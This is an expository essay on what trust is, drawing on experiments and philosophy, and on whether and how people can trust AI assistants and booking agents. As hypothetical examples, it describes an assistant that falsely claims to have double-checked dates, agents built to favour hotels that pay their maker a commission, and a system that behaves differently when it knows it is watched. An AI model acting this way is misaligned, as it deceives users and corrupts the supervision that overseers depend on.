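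However, people who like gambling do not seem to be especially trusting. Karlan suspected that the "trusting" players among his microlender's clients were just gamblers, but two studies reviewed by Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that players' choices between gambles for money did not predict whether they would trust a partner. In one of the two, though, self-described thrill-seekers did trust more. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2012) cites an experiment by Daniel Houser and colleagues in which attitudes to risk predicted how people bet on a computer but not whether they trusted a person.

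Bohnet and Zeckhauser thought such comparisons were unfair, because the gambles had different payoffs from the trust game and affected no one else. They designed three games with the same payoffs for the first player. He could take a certain $10 or take a chance on getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a partner decided which, by either giving them both $15 or leaving him with $8 and taking $22 herself. In the second game, a draw from an urn of marbles decided, and the partner received the same amounts but had no choice. The third game used the urn but had no partner.

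The researchers did not tell the first players the odds, but asked each how likely the $15 would have to be before they would take the chance. A player who took it risked $2 of the certain $10 to gain another $5, so Coleman's rule gives a threshold of 2/7, about 29 per cent.

| Who or what decided | First players | Average chance of $15 they required |
|---|---|---|
| Urn, no partner | 25 | 37% |
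| Urn, with a passive partner | 29 | 32% |
| Partner | 31 | 54% |

People were therefore close to Coleman's threshold when marbles decided the outcome, and far above it when a person did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being cheated that comes on top of the lost money. As a rough estimate, if the average player otherwise cared only about average winnings, he valued the $8 at about $7.65 when it came from the urn and at about $4.13 when it came from a partner who had cheated him. Betrayal was then about as bad as losing another $3.50, more than the $2 he actually lost.

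Other dislikes could produce the same gap. The first players may not have wanted to give up control to another person, or to judge a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that they cannot separate these explanations with their data, but they favor betrayal as the explanation. They point to other experiments in which employers paid to punish workers who had accepted a generous wage and then shirked. Someone who only disliked losing control would have no reason to do that. The players were all students recruited around Boston, but Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same reluctance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States (*Betrayal Aversion*, 2008).

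A defender of the calculated bet can account for this result by adding the pain of betrayal to L, since losses in Coleman's rule need not be financial. But this makes the rule harder to test, because if researchers can add whatever loss makes a person's choice fit the rule, no choice could count against it.

### When people trust against the odds

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer found nearly the opposite. *Trust versus Rationality* reviews their experiments with a simpler game. A player can keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, for whom it becomes $20. The partner then returns $10 or keeps everything. The player stands to gain or lose $5, so by Coleman's rule he should give the money away if he thinks the partner is more likely than not to share.

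In the first of two studies, players put the chance that their partner would share the money at 45 per cent on average, but said they would need a 62 per cent chance of winning to make the same bet in a lottery. In the second, the figures were 59 and 75 per cent. Based on each player's two answers, only 30 per cent in each study should have given up their $5, but 64 per cent did so in the first and 56 per cent in the second. This was the better choice, since 79 and 90 per cent of partners, respectively, shared the money. Players who kept their $5 because they expected little from strangers lost out.

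Dunning and colleagues think that people give the money because it would be rude to suggest, by keeping the $5, that their partner is a cheat. They tested this by making some partners flip a coin instead of choosing, so that keeping the money no longer implied a judgment of the partner's character. The coin slightly improved the players' odds, yet the share who gave their money fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Players also reported that keeping the $5 was less disrespectful when a coin decided.

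Players' feelings fit this explanation too. Those who expected to feel tense or guilty about *withholding* the money were more likely to hand it over. These expected feelings explained 13 per cent of the variation in trusting, compared with 9 per cent for players' estimates of the odds and 0.3 per cent for tolerance of risk. Of those who gave the money, 41 per cent said they didn't want to or were ambivalent. They don't seem to have been trying to look good to the experimenter, because people trusted just as often when nobody could see what they chose.

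In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) then looked for betrayal aversion directly. They ran two studies with 841 participants in total, varied the payoffs, and made sure participants thought they were equally likely to win in the trust game and the lottery. They found no sign of betrayal aversion, and participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery.

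The two sets of results may differ because the researchers asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players named the odds they would require from partners in general, and demanding high odds that way doesn't insult anyone. Dunning's players had to say yes or no to one partner. If politeness explains the difference, people should seem warier when they state a general policy than when they face an individual. No experiment described here put both questions to the same people to test this.

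Both sets of results count against the idea that people treat a stranger as a lottery with the same prizes. The second is also a problem for the 1995 definition, in which the trustor accepts vulnerability *because* she expects the other party to perform. A player who thinks his partner will probably keep the money, but hands it over out of politeness, acts trustingly without that expectation. The stakes were also tiny, and when the researchers asked players why they had given the money, the most common answer was "It's only $5". The same people had refused to bet $5 on a lottery, so the small stake can't fully explain their choice, but politeness might matter much less if a player stood to lose £300.

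### Does the word "trust" add anything?

In *On Trust*, a LessWrong essay, John Wentworth (2023) argues that people could mostly do without the concept of trust. The phrase "I decided to trust her" puzzles him because he thinks people do not decide what to believe. When someone tells him that a drug prevents cancer, he asks how she came to say so. If she is a friend who checks the statistics in medical papers, he takes the claim seriously. If she got it from the news, he mostly ignores it. Once he has worked out how likely the claim is to be true, he sees no further need for the concept of trust.

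Wentworth can best make sense of trust as an unspoken contract. Alice commits to telling the truth, and her listener commits to believing her and to punishing her if she turns out to be wrong. Wentworth thinks such contracts rarely work. His mother repeats a lot of what she reads in the news, and however honest she is, she can't guarantee that it is true. People also seldom realise they have agreed to anything, and he expects many would become less confident if offered a bet. Worse, if Alice discovers she was wrong, the contract gives her a reason to hide it.

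Several readers replied that he had misidentified what trust is. One pointed to computer security, where saying that Alice is "trusted" to guard the cookie jar means that she is able to leave it unguarded. One can plainly decide to let her guard it alone. Another defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable. If you are 95 per cent sure that someone is on your side, you can still choose between a plan that hurts you if they are not and one that protects you.

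The flight example supports this reply. A woman who is 95 per cent sure that her assistant will book correctly should not let it book unchecked if a mistake would cost £300. If a mistake would cost only £100, the threshold falls to 87 per cent, so she should let it. Her decision changes while her belief stays the same, so she can't be deciding what to believe.

But Wentworth can accept all of this. The two decisions differ because the stakes differ, and the size of the loss and a belief about the odds explain both without any mention of trust. To show that he has left something out, his critics need people who differ in their willingness to take a risk even though their beliefs and stakes are the same. The coin-flip experiment comes close. The money at stake stayed the same and the odds improved slightly, but far fewer players were willing to risk their $5 once the partner no longer had a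 choice.

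## Can anyone other than the user bring trust about?

In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that talk of building trust gets the task backwards, because trust is "given by other people" and the party who wants it cannot produce it alone. That party can only be trustworthy and give others usable evidence of it. Her argument applies to companies that sell AI systems, which often say they want to build trust in them.

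O'Neill also thinks that "more trust" is a stupid aim. The investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and not the rest, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she wouldn't trust them to post a letter, because they forget.

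Her example of usable evidence is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. A shop would lose far more money on such an offer if its socks were bad than if they were good, so the offer is evidence of their quality. The maker of an AI assistant could likewise offer to pay for any flight it books on the wrong day. But this also reduces what the customer can lose. If the company always pays in full and at once, the customer hardly needs to trust the assistant to book flights, but does need to trust the company to pay.

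Other kinds of evidence are useless to people deciding whether to trust an AI. In *What makes a Good Auditor*, a lecture on trust and audit, O'Neill said that marketers often claim 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, when they easily can. Likewise, the number of people who use a chatbot shows that others trust it, but they may be wrong to.

### Can the user decide to trust?

Even if trust is the user's to give, Baier thought that adults cannot give it whenever they like. Saying "Trust me!" may reassure people who already trust the speaker, but anyone else will want to know why they should.

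Baier made an exception for promises. On David Hume's account, which she mostly accepted, a person who makes a promise agrees that nobody should trust him again if he breaks it. This penalty lets a stranger decide to trust him for a limited time on a limited matter, even if he feels no particular kindness toward the stranger. Baier thought philosophers were wrong to treat promising as the normal case of trust, because it depends on existing customs and punishments, and on people having enough standing for others to accept their word.

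Holton thinks that people can decide to trust in other cases too. In his drama class example, the person about to fall feels that she is deciding whether to trust the others to catch her, and Holton accepts that she is. Since she can't simply decide to believe that they will catch her, he concludes that trusting them doesn't require that belief.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, replies that two things could be happening at that moment. The person may go over what she knows about the group and find that she believes they will catch her. If she is still frightened, she can dismiss the fear as irrational. Or she may be unable to settle the question and let herself fall anyway, perhaps because she doesn't want to hurt anyone's feelings. In that case her fear is reasonable, and she has only decided that the fall is worth the risk. Hieronymi calls this second case "entrusting" and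 reserves "full-fledged" trust for cases that include the belief.

Hieronymi supports the distinction with an example. Two people agree in the morning to meet for dinner. Later, one of them learns that the other's friends are celebrating that evening at her favourite restaurant. He doubts that she will come to dinner, but goes and waits for her. She comes, and he tells her how he overcame his doubts. Hieronymi thinks the woman would be less impressed by his decision than bothered that he had doubted her.

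If full trust includes a belief, only reasons that bear on whether that belief is true can support it. Someone may have other reasons to trust, such as helping a friendship or meeting a manager's expectations, but these don't make the other person more likely to do what they are trusted to do. Hieronymi concludes that the more someone needs such reasons, the less she trusts.

Holton could answer that trust comes in degrees, and that the dinner guest was merely less confident than his friend would have liked. Hieronymi's other main case is harder for Holton to answer. A friend accused of a serious mistake at work says she is innocent and asks you to trust her. She wants you to believe her. You could decide to act as though she were innocent, but that would only be giving her the benefit of the doubt. Unlike in a trust fall, deciding to act can't substitute for the belief.

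Frost-Arnold (2014), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, looks for a position between the two. She holds that trusting someone means planning on the premise that they will do something, and that a person can accept a premise without believing it. People can therefore choose to trust, either to simplify their plans, which she calls coping trust, or to avoid wronging someone whose word others unfairly doubt. The consultant with a train to catch might be showing coping trust when she plans her afternoon on the assumption that her assistant's reply is correct. However, this is very close to what Holton and others call reliance, and she could plan around a bus timetable in the same way.

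### Choosing the act and choosing the attitude

The 1995 definition makes trust a willingness, not a belief. Hieronymi thinks that intentions have the same limitation as beliefs, even though people might seem to have more control over what they are willing to do than over what they believe. The philosopher Gregory Kavka made the same point about intentions in 1983 with a puzzle about a prize for intending to drink a mild poison, and his puzzle can be adapted to the consultant.

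Suppose a user thinks her assistant makes too many mistakes. Her boss offers her £100 if at midnight tonight she is willing to let it send tomorrow's replies without reading them first. He will pay her even if she does read them tomorrow. She would like the money, but she knows that by morning she will have no reason to leave the replies unread, so she can't make herself willing at midnight. If the boss instead paid her for leaving them unread, she could easily do that, but she would be taking the risk for the money, and her opinion of the assistant would be no better than before.

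So a user grants trust mainly in the sense that she can choose to act trustingly. Neither she nor anyone who asks for her trust can choose the attitude directly, but she can influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people cultivate trust by putting themselves where they will notice evidence of others' trustworthiness. The consultant might let the assistant handle lunch invitations for a month before deciding whether to trust it with clients. By the end of the month, she may trust it more, or she may have found that it can't be trusted with the invitations.

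### Trusting people to make them better

Parents who lend a teenager the car in the hope of making him more responsible seem to choose to trust him without evidence that he is trustworthy. Hieronymi would say that they entrust the car to him but don't fully trust him, and that he could fairly complain about not being fully trusted.

Victoria McGeer, whose view the encyclopedia contrasts with Hieronymi's, thinks that trust is *more* substantial when it goes beyond the evidence. The parents' hope can have "a galvanizing effect" on how the teenager sees himself, and he may behave better as a result. If he is likely to respond this way, the parents also have evidence for trusting him. Suppose he has a 60 per cent chance of taking care of the car if they lend it grudgingly, and an 80 per cent chance if they lend it hopefully. Parents who relied on the first figure would underestimate him. Coleman's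 rule assumes that the chance of good performance is fixed before anyone decides to trust, but here it depends on how the parents lend the car.

Philip Pettit argues that people behave well when trusted because they desire esteem. Being trusted shows them that others think well of them, and they want to keep that good opinion. This gives a calculating parent a reason to hand a son the keys, but other philosophers have objected that a parent who deliberately plays on the boy's vanity isn't really trusting him.

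The consultant can't improve her assistant this way, because the date in a draft is already right or wrong by the time she decides whether to read it.

### Supervision and assurance

A company that cannot give its customers a reason to trust its product could instead offer them ways to supervise it. In the flight-booking example, the traveller had less to lose when she checked each booking, so she needed less trust to keep using the assistant.

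In a 1992 article quoted in *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier wrote that trust "cannot be given except by those who have only limited knowledge" of the trusted party, and usually even less control. Even an all-knowing and all-powerful God therefore could not trust anyone. A user who read every draft her assistant wrote and could undo every message it sent would be in much the same position.

Arnon Keren, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, makes this part of the definition of trust. He holds that reasons to trust someone are also reasons against taking precautions in case they fail. This seems right about a wife who goes through her husband's phone, but less so about a manager who checks everybody's expenses because company rules require it. The manager may trust some of her staff completely. Her checks reduce her risk, but they are weak evidence of her attitude. Records of how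 people supervise AI agents have the same limit, since they show which steps a user approved but not what the user would have allowed without a stop button.

In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), the social psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi used "assurance" for the security that does not depend on trust. They defined it as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead him to cooperate. They kept the word "trust" for a bias in how people judge a partner they have incomplete information about. This bias is closer to propensity in the 1995 model than to willingness to accept a particular risk.

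On this distinction, a mother has assurance about a babysitter who badly needs the work she gives him every Friday. Hardin would call the same case trust, because the sitter has made her interests part of his own. The Yamagishis thought that assurance could have a drawback, because people who stay with one committed partner avoid being cheated but miss better offers elsewhere. They hypothesised that trust helps people to leave such partners.

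A writer in The Hedgehog Review (2001) draws a similar line between trust and confidence. He says he does not, strictly speaking, trust his daughter's doctor, but has confidence in the doctor's abilities and in the system that awarded her degree. In general, he is confident when he knows a system will penalize anyone who breaks an agreement. Professional licences and liability laws for AI could give users this kind of confidence even if they had no opinion of the AI itself.

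### What control does to trust

Mayer and colleagues warned in 1995 that a strong control system in an organisation could prevent trust from developing. If an employee behaves well under close supervision, his manager may think he does so only because of the supervision, and so learn nothing about his integrity. Lloyd Strickland had found something similar in a 1958 experiment. Supervisors checked one of two workers much more often than the other, although both did equally good work, and afterwards had less trust in the one they had checked more often.

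In their 2007 paper, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis also wrote that when the perceived risk is greater than the trust, a control system can lower the risk to a level that the trust can cover. For example, a supervisor who would give an employee a £50,000 account but not an £80,000 one could hand over the larger account and require a second signature on any contract that puts more than £50,000 at risk. The employee then gets a chance he would not otherwise have had, but the supervisor learns less about what the employee would do with the whole amount.

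The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a different drawback of control in an experiment published in 2006. They paired each "principal" with an "agent", who had 120 points and could give up as many as he liked. The principal received two points for every point the agent gave up. The principal could leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum, and each agent stated in advance what he would give in both cases. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

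When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if the principal left them free and only 17.5 if she imposed it. Imposing the minimum therefore reduced what the average principal received from 46 points to 35. A minimum of 5 lowered the average amount given even more, from about 25 to about 12. A minimum of 20 did little harm overall, because it forced the least generous agents to give much more than they wanted to. Most of the principals who could impose a minimum of 10 chose not to. Most of the agents who gave less when controlled said they took the control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

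In later experiments of this type, the drop disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. This suggests that agents object less to a minimum than to being singled out for one.

If resentment explains these results, they may not carry over to software. The consultant can read every draft her AI assistant writes for a year, and it won't put less effort into the next one out of resentment. But the people who work with the software can still resent control. An employee who must ask a manager to approve each of her assistant's emails may well conclude that the manager distrusts *her*.

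The problem that Mayer and colleagues described lies with the person watching, so it could arise with software too. But an ordinary program doesn't work more carefully because someone is checking it, so its record under supervision is a fair guide to how it will perform alone. This would not be true of a system that could tell when it was being watched and behaved differently. The user also has to keep track of the errors she corrects. If she remembers only that her clients received correct dates, she will credit the assistant with her own corrections.

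### When checks give people reasons to trust

Monitoring can therefore reduce the trust a user needs today and give her grounds for more of it later. A consultant who reads 200 drafts and finds two wrong dates learns how often the drafts contain such errors, which she could otherwise have learned only from clients' complaints. O'Neill makes the same case for audit, which she says gives institutions an incentive to behave well and gives outsiders evidence about whether they do. Investors, for example, may refuse to put their savings into a company without a clean audit.

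Many checks do neither job well. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork now took longer than delivering the baby. League tables that rank schools by the number of exam passes above a certain grade are easy to read, but they assume that a good mark means the same in every subject. A company that published one overall accuracy score for its assistant would similarly assume that all errors matter equally, although a client who gets the wrong price is much worse off than one who gets a misspelt greeting.

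In the lecture on audit, O'Neill also says that two or three decades of increasing accountability were accompanied by declining trust. She undermines this claim in her TEDx talk, where she says that opinion polls show little evidence of a decline. Twenty years earlier, people already mistrusted politicians and journalists and trusted judges and nurses, as they still do. In *What ought we do*, an interview for the Holberg Prize, she says such polls have "absolutely no point" as a way of finding out whether to place trust in complex matters. The midwife's complaint and the flaw in the league tables do not depend on whether trust in general has fallen.

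### Reasons and manipulation

Madoff got many people to trust him without being trustworthy, so O'Neill's claim that trust comes from other people can't mean that only those people can cause it. She acknowledges that misplaced trust is valuable to people who dupe others, and that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

A product's design can gain users' trust by deceiving them. Suppose a company sells two equally accurate versions of an email assistant. One adds "I have double-checked the dates" to every draft, although it has checked nothing. Some users stop reading the drafts as a result. They are now more willing to accept risk from this version, even though it is no more trustworthy than the other.

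Wanting to influence customers and hoping to profit can't be what makes the false message manipulative, because a company that publishes its assistant's errors does both. Baier's test for trust between people distinguishes the two cases better. She held that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance.

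Her main example is a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. If he counts on her love for them, she can learn this without loving them any less. But if he counts on her fear of poverty, or on her failure to notice that he exploits her, finding out will give her a reason to resist. The test also applies to the wife if she relies on him being too gullible to notice that she deceives him. Baier added that a husband who relied only on threats would be wise to leave his wife almost no discretion, since she could use any she had against him. Once he lets her make her own decisions, he has to trust her to some extent.

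The false message fails the test because it works only as long as users don't know that the company is relying on their ignorance. Most of them would start reading their drafts again if they found out. The published errors pass because a customer can know exactly why the company publishes them and still find them informative.

A cheerful voice is harder to classify because some users would be annoyed to learn that the company chose it to win them over, while others wouldn't care. Baier expected such differences, since some people mind much less than others when someone takes advantage of their good nature. She also allowed for exceptions. The police, for instance, rely partly on criminals' fear of them, and criminals stay afraid even when they know this. Her test assumes that people normally have enough pride to resent being used, and she admitted that without such pride "all sorts of horrendous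 forms of trust" might pass the test.

Trust can also pass the test and still be misplaced, because the test detects concealment but not honest mistakes. A company may sincerely believe that its assistant is excellent, tell its customers everything it knows, and be wrong.

This test is also hard for users to apply on their own. A wife who investigates what her husband is really relying on has usually stopped trusting him already, and users have no access to a company's reasons for its design choices. An outside auditor could apply the test for them by making the company tell some users why it added a feature, then checking how many still let the assistant send emails they haven't read.

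## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

A woman going to a family wedding gives her bank card to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task without instructions for each step. She asks it to spend up to £600 on the best-value hotel room near the church, and doesn't ask to see the booking first. The agent could book a non-refundable £450 room for the wrong weekend, and she would find out at the reception desk. It could also book a £540 room in a hotel that pays the agent's maker a commission, although an equally good hotel across the road charges £450. She might never find out that she had overpaid by £90.

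She is willing to be vulnerable to what the agent does with her money, so by the 1995 definition she seems to trust it. However, Mayer and colleagues meant the definition to apply only when the trustor sees the trustee as acting towards her "with volition", or of its own will. This condition depends on how she sees the agent, not on what the agent is. If she pictures it as trying to please her, her attitude counts as trust. If her brother gives the same agent his own card but thinks of it as an elaborate booking form, the definition doesn't cover him, although he takes the same risk.

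The three qualities that make people seem trustworthy in the 1995 model also fit software unevenly. Ability is easy to apply, because the woman can ask how many bookings the agent gets right. Benevolence is harder, because the agent has no profit motive but its maker does. People judge integrity partly by whether the trustee's actions match its words, and the woman can check this by comparing the agent's report with her bank statement. But they also look for a strong sense of justice, and it is hard to say what that would be in a booking agent.

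### Trusting the people behind the software

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this proposal is mistaken. He sorts theories of trust into three groups. Rational accounts treat trust as a calculated bet, affective accounts require the trustor to expect goodwill, and normative accounts require her to expect the other party to do what it ought to.

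Ryan accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it, which is all that the rational account of trust requires. But the system fails the other two accounts because it feels nothing about the person relying on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. He thinks the rational account describes only reliance, and concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

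Much of his case depends on the difference between betrayal and disappointment. He discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. When his wife needs to get to hospital, Tavani tells the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, because its programming left it no choice.

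Ryan also wants to keep the blame on people, though some philosophers think it unfair to blame designers for machines that learn and that nobody fully controls. He argues that if carmakers could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, they would probably release cars sooner and more people would get hurt. On his view, the woman whose agent booked a room for the wrong weekend can be disappointed in the agent, but only people can have breached her trust, for example by selling it without adequate precautions. But if the company tested the agent carefully and told her that it gets one booking in 200 wrong, nobody has betrayed her, because she accepted a known risk.

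He wrote only about narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, because he considered more general systems speculative. An agent that can book a hotel, write a program and answer letters doesn't fit the definition of narrow AI well, but his argument doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do. An agent that planned the whole wedding would still fail his test if it couldn't care about the couple or answer for its mistakes.

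The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a less restrictive view from Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can trust only things with wills. She counted firms and government bodies among these, and allowed that an agent could be "natural or artificial". On her view, people can trust an AI only if it has a will, and an ability to plan might be some evidence that it does.

Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying the idea of trust to AI, but sets out objections to arguments like Ryan's. Some people do experience trust in AI systems, and people trust other things that aren't human, such as animals and institutions. Ryan would say that people who trust an AI have misplaced their trust. But misplaced trust is still trust, just as Madoff's investors trusted him while he was defrauding them. If trust is an attitude of the trustor, as in the 1995 definition, Ryan has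 given reasons why people shouldn't trust AI, but hasn't shown that they can't.

The commission is harder for the woman to detect than the wrong weekend. Security expert Schneier describes a very similar case in his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, where he asks whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because it is the best deal or because the AI company "got a kickback". He separates trust in a friend's intentions from trust in strangers and systems when laws and technology make them predictable. Someone who needs a package delivered, for example, can ask a friend or go to the post office. Schneier calls both trust, and thinks that AI could deserve the kind people have in the post office.

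Schneier warns that people will mistake a service for a friend because it talks like one. He calls many online services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user but also serve their owners. Online shops, for instance, give good positions to products whose sellers have paid for them. He expects AI assistants to do the same unless governments intervene, and wants companies to have a legal duty to act in users' interests, as doctors and lawyers do. If a company designed its agent to favour hotels that pay, the agent is working as intended when it chooses one. The company has let down the woman using it, and on Schneier's view she may also have mistaken a service for a friend.

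### Trust with nobody on the other side

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that doesn't have to be placed in a person or company. It means relying on something and no longer asking whether it will work. Walkers crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes have to rely on the ground, but they test every step. On a pavement, they think about something else. Nguyen would say that they trust the pavement and distrust the field. One uneven slab doesn't end that trust, because it is a settled tendency not to question.

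Climbers acquire this attitude on purpose. They jump off and let the rope catch them again and again until falling bores them, then climb higher and repeat. They can have good evidence that the rope will hold long before they stop thinking about it, so trusting the rope involves more than having good reasons to trust it.

Nguyen compares objects to parts of the body to explain how an object could betray someone. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or a shaking hand, even though no promise was broken, because they had counted it as part of themselves. He thinks people bring some objects into their own functioning in a similar way. If a bookshelf collapses, its owner is annoyed, but she reacts more sharply when her car's steering fails or her phone starts scrolling at random. Nguyen doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism, and he presents this as one form of trust alongside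 trust in people.

One reply is that someone who feels betrayed by her phone is really angry with the company that made it, and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds a view of this kind. Nguyen answers with the example of a climber deciding whether to use an old rope. She wants to know what has happened to the rope since she bought it, not whether the manufacturer had goodwill. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how the systems work. This second argument is weaker, because a company can be responsible for selling something it doesn't understand.

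Other philosophers agree that people can trust objects. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people sometimes really trust a ladder to hold their weight. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic kind of trust that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and that people can place in artefacts as well as in one another.

Under the 1995 definition, the trustor must recognise the risk, whereas Nguyen's trustor has put it out of mind. Luhmann would probably have called the walkers' attitude to the pavement "confidence". The woman could trust the agent in both senses if she thinks about the risk when she hands over her card, accepts it, and then forgets about it. If she instead checks her banking app every ten minutes, she is still taking the risk, but she doesn't trust the agent in Nguyen's sense.

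In that sense the agent itself lets her down when it books the wrong weekend, much as her memory would if she misremembered the date. The comparison fits the commission less well, because a bad memory doesn't earn anyone else money. But Nguyen's account does explain why she would be easy to exploit, since someone who has stopped asking whether the agent works has probably also stopped asking whose interests it serves.

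### Doing what it is for

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) ask what would make an AI system deserve trust. Governments and companies publish lists of requirements, such as safety, fairness and explainability, without explaining why a property belongs on them. Theories of trustworthiness in people often require goodwill or good character, but we can ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without first finding out whether it has a character.

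They consider adapting Hawley's commitment account by treating what the designers intended as the AI's commitments. Their counterexample is a cancer-detection system that can't recognise the simplest, most ordinary tumours because its designers left out that ability. It does everything its designers intended and so keeps all its commitments, but it is plainly less trustworthy than a system that finds those tumours.

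On Simion and Kelp's account, a trustworthy AI has a strong disposition to meet the obligations that come with its function. A knife has the function of cutting both because its designer meant it to cut and because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. The heart, which nobody designed, has the function of pumping blood because our ancestors' hearts did so and kept them alive. When an artefact's design and history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. Cancer-detection systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that misses ordinary tumours does not meet its obligations, even if it works exactly as designed.

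The same reasoning shows when explainability matters. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because people need to know why a bank refused them a mortgage. A diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, who could understand little of the explanation, though their doctors might want one.

By this standard, an agent that often books the wrong weekend is not a trustworthy booking agent, however its users feel about it. On this theory the failure is the agent's, but that doesn't settle who owes the woman £450. It is also unclear why having a function should create an obligation, since a blunt knife is a bad knife but hasn't neglected a duty.

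The commission is a more serious problem for the theory. Suppose that agents which favour paying hotels earn more money, so companies build more of them. Favouring those hotels is then part of the agents' design and helps to explain why such agents continue to exist, so the agent seems to do its job properly even when it overcharges the woman. Simion and Kelp could reply that only benefits to users count, but they would need to explain why, which a theory based on goodwill can easily do. Song argues against them in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that nothing can be trustworthy without goodwill.

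New kinds of agent have little history of success, so their obligations would have to come almost entirely from their design, which was the source that failed in the cancer example.

### Competence and alignment

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), of Google Research and Google DeepMind, accept in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that AI systems lack human motives and commitments. They still apply the word "trust" to assistants, because users cannot be certain what a complex and partly autonomous system will do. They argue that "reliance" describes such systems poorly if it means counting on something that behaves as regularly as a clock.

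Uncertainty alone can't be enough for trust, since farmers are uncertain about the rain too. Unlike the rain, an assistant has a developer with interests of its own. Manzini and colleagues therefore say that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and expect competence and alignment from each. An assistant is competent if it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned if it fits the user's values and interests. Its developer needs the skill to build such an assistant, as well as the motives and commitments to do so. In the wedding example, the woman needs all of the following to be true.

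| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It can book the right dates | It looks for the room that suits her best |
| Developer | It can find and fix errors with dates | It doesn't put hotels' payments ahead of her interests |

Getting the weekend wrong is a failure of the agent's competence, and perhaps of the developer's if better testing would have caught the error. The commission is a failure of the developer's alignment. Manzini and colleagues give nearly the same example, of a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend although it is designed to favour companies that have paid for access to her.

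An agent can also be misaligned without anyone intending it. If it takes "best value" to mean the most floor space for the money, it may book a huge room above a nightclub. Such an agent is able to find a quiet room but has misread what the woman wants.

Alignment in this account combines what the 1995 model calls benevolence and integrity, which hides a useful difference between them. Suppose the agent tells the woman before she pays that its maker gets a commission from the hotel. The agent has been honest, but it still isn't on her side. In the 1995 model, she could rate its integrity high and its benevolence low, and look at the hotel across the road.

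Manzini and colleagues called their 2024 paper speculative because highly capable assistants that could act across many areas did not yet exist. Such agents now carry out long tasks, and as Manzini and colleagues point out, an agent that performs many steps without supervision has more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time. It may also have to compete with other people's agents, for instance for the same concert tickets.

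None of this gives the agent feelings or makes it answerable for what it does, so Ryan has no reason to change his mind. But an agent that searches, compares prices and pays seems to act of its own will more than a booking form does, so more of its users may see it the way the 1995 definition requires, whether or not they are right to.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give more exact definitions in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Like the 1995 definition, these depend on how the user sees the system. They count automation as AI only when the user attributes intent to it, and otherwise speak of reliance.

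Trust also requires a risk that the user recognises, as in the 1995 definition. Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a loan officer who uses a credit score produced by AI. If the score is wrong, the applicant may later default. The officer can trust the model only if she wants to avoid a default and understands that the score could be wrong. The applicant's risk is that the bank will refuse him a loan he deserves or charge him too much interest. Jacovi and colleagues say that he can trust the model too, if he has a choice about its use.

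The officer must also trust the model to do something in particular. In this account, that is called a contract, an idea taken partly from Hawley. A contract can cover any behaviour that is useful to the user, such as giving correct scores or not discriminating by race. It applies in a particular context, because a model that handles familiar cases well may do badly on unusual ones.

Even a contract that a model will be correct needs care. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin flip, but is right more often about some groups than others. For example, a bank's model might be right about 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who learns this can follow the scores for salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed. She now knows when to trust the model, even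 though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

Under their full definition, a person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. She distrusts the model if she believes it can't keep the contract and therefore doesn't accept that vulnerability. The model is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it really can keep it.

Jacovi and colleagues also give a test for whether trust is warranted, meaning caused by the model's trustworthiness. The officer's trust is warranted if it would change when the model's ability to keep the contract changed and everything else stayed the same. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and polished interfaces, so an officer who trusts a system for its polish will often be right. But she would trust it just as much if someone secretly put a worse model behind the same interface,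 so her trust is unwarranted even when the scores are good.

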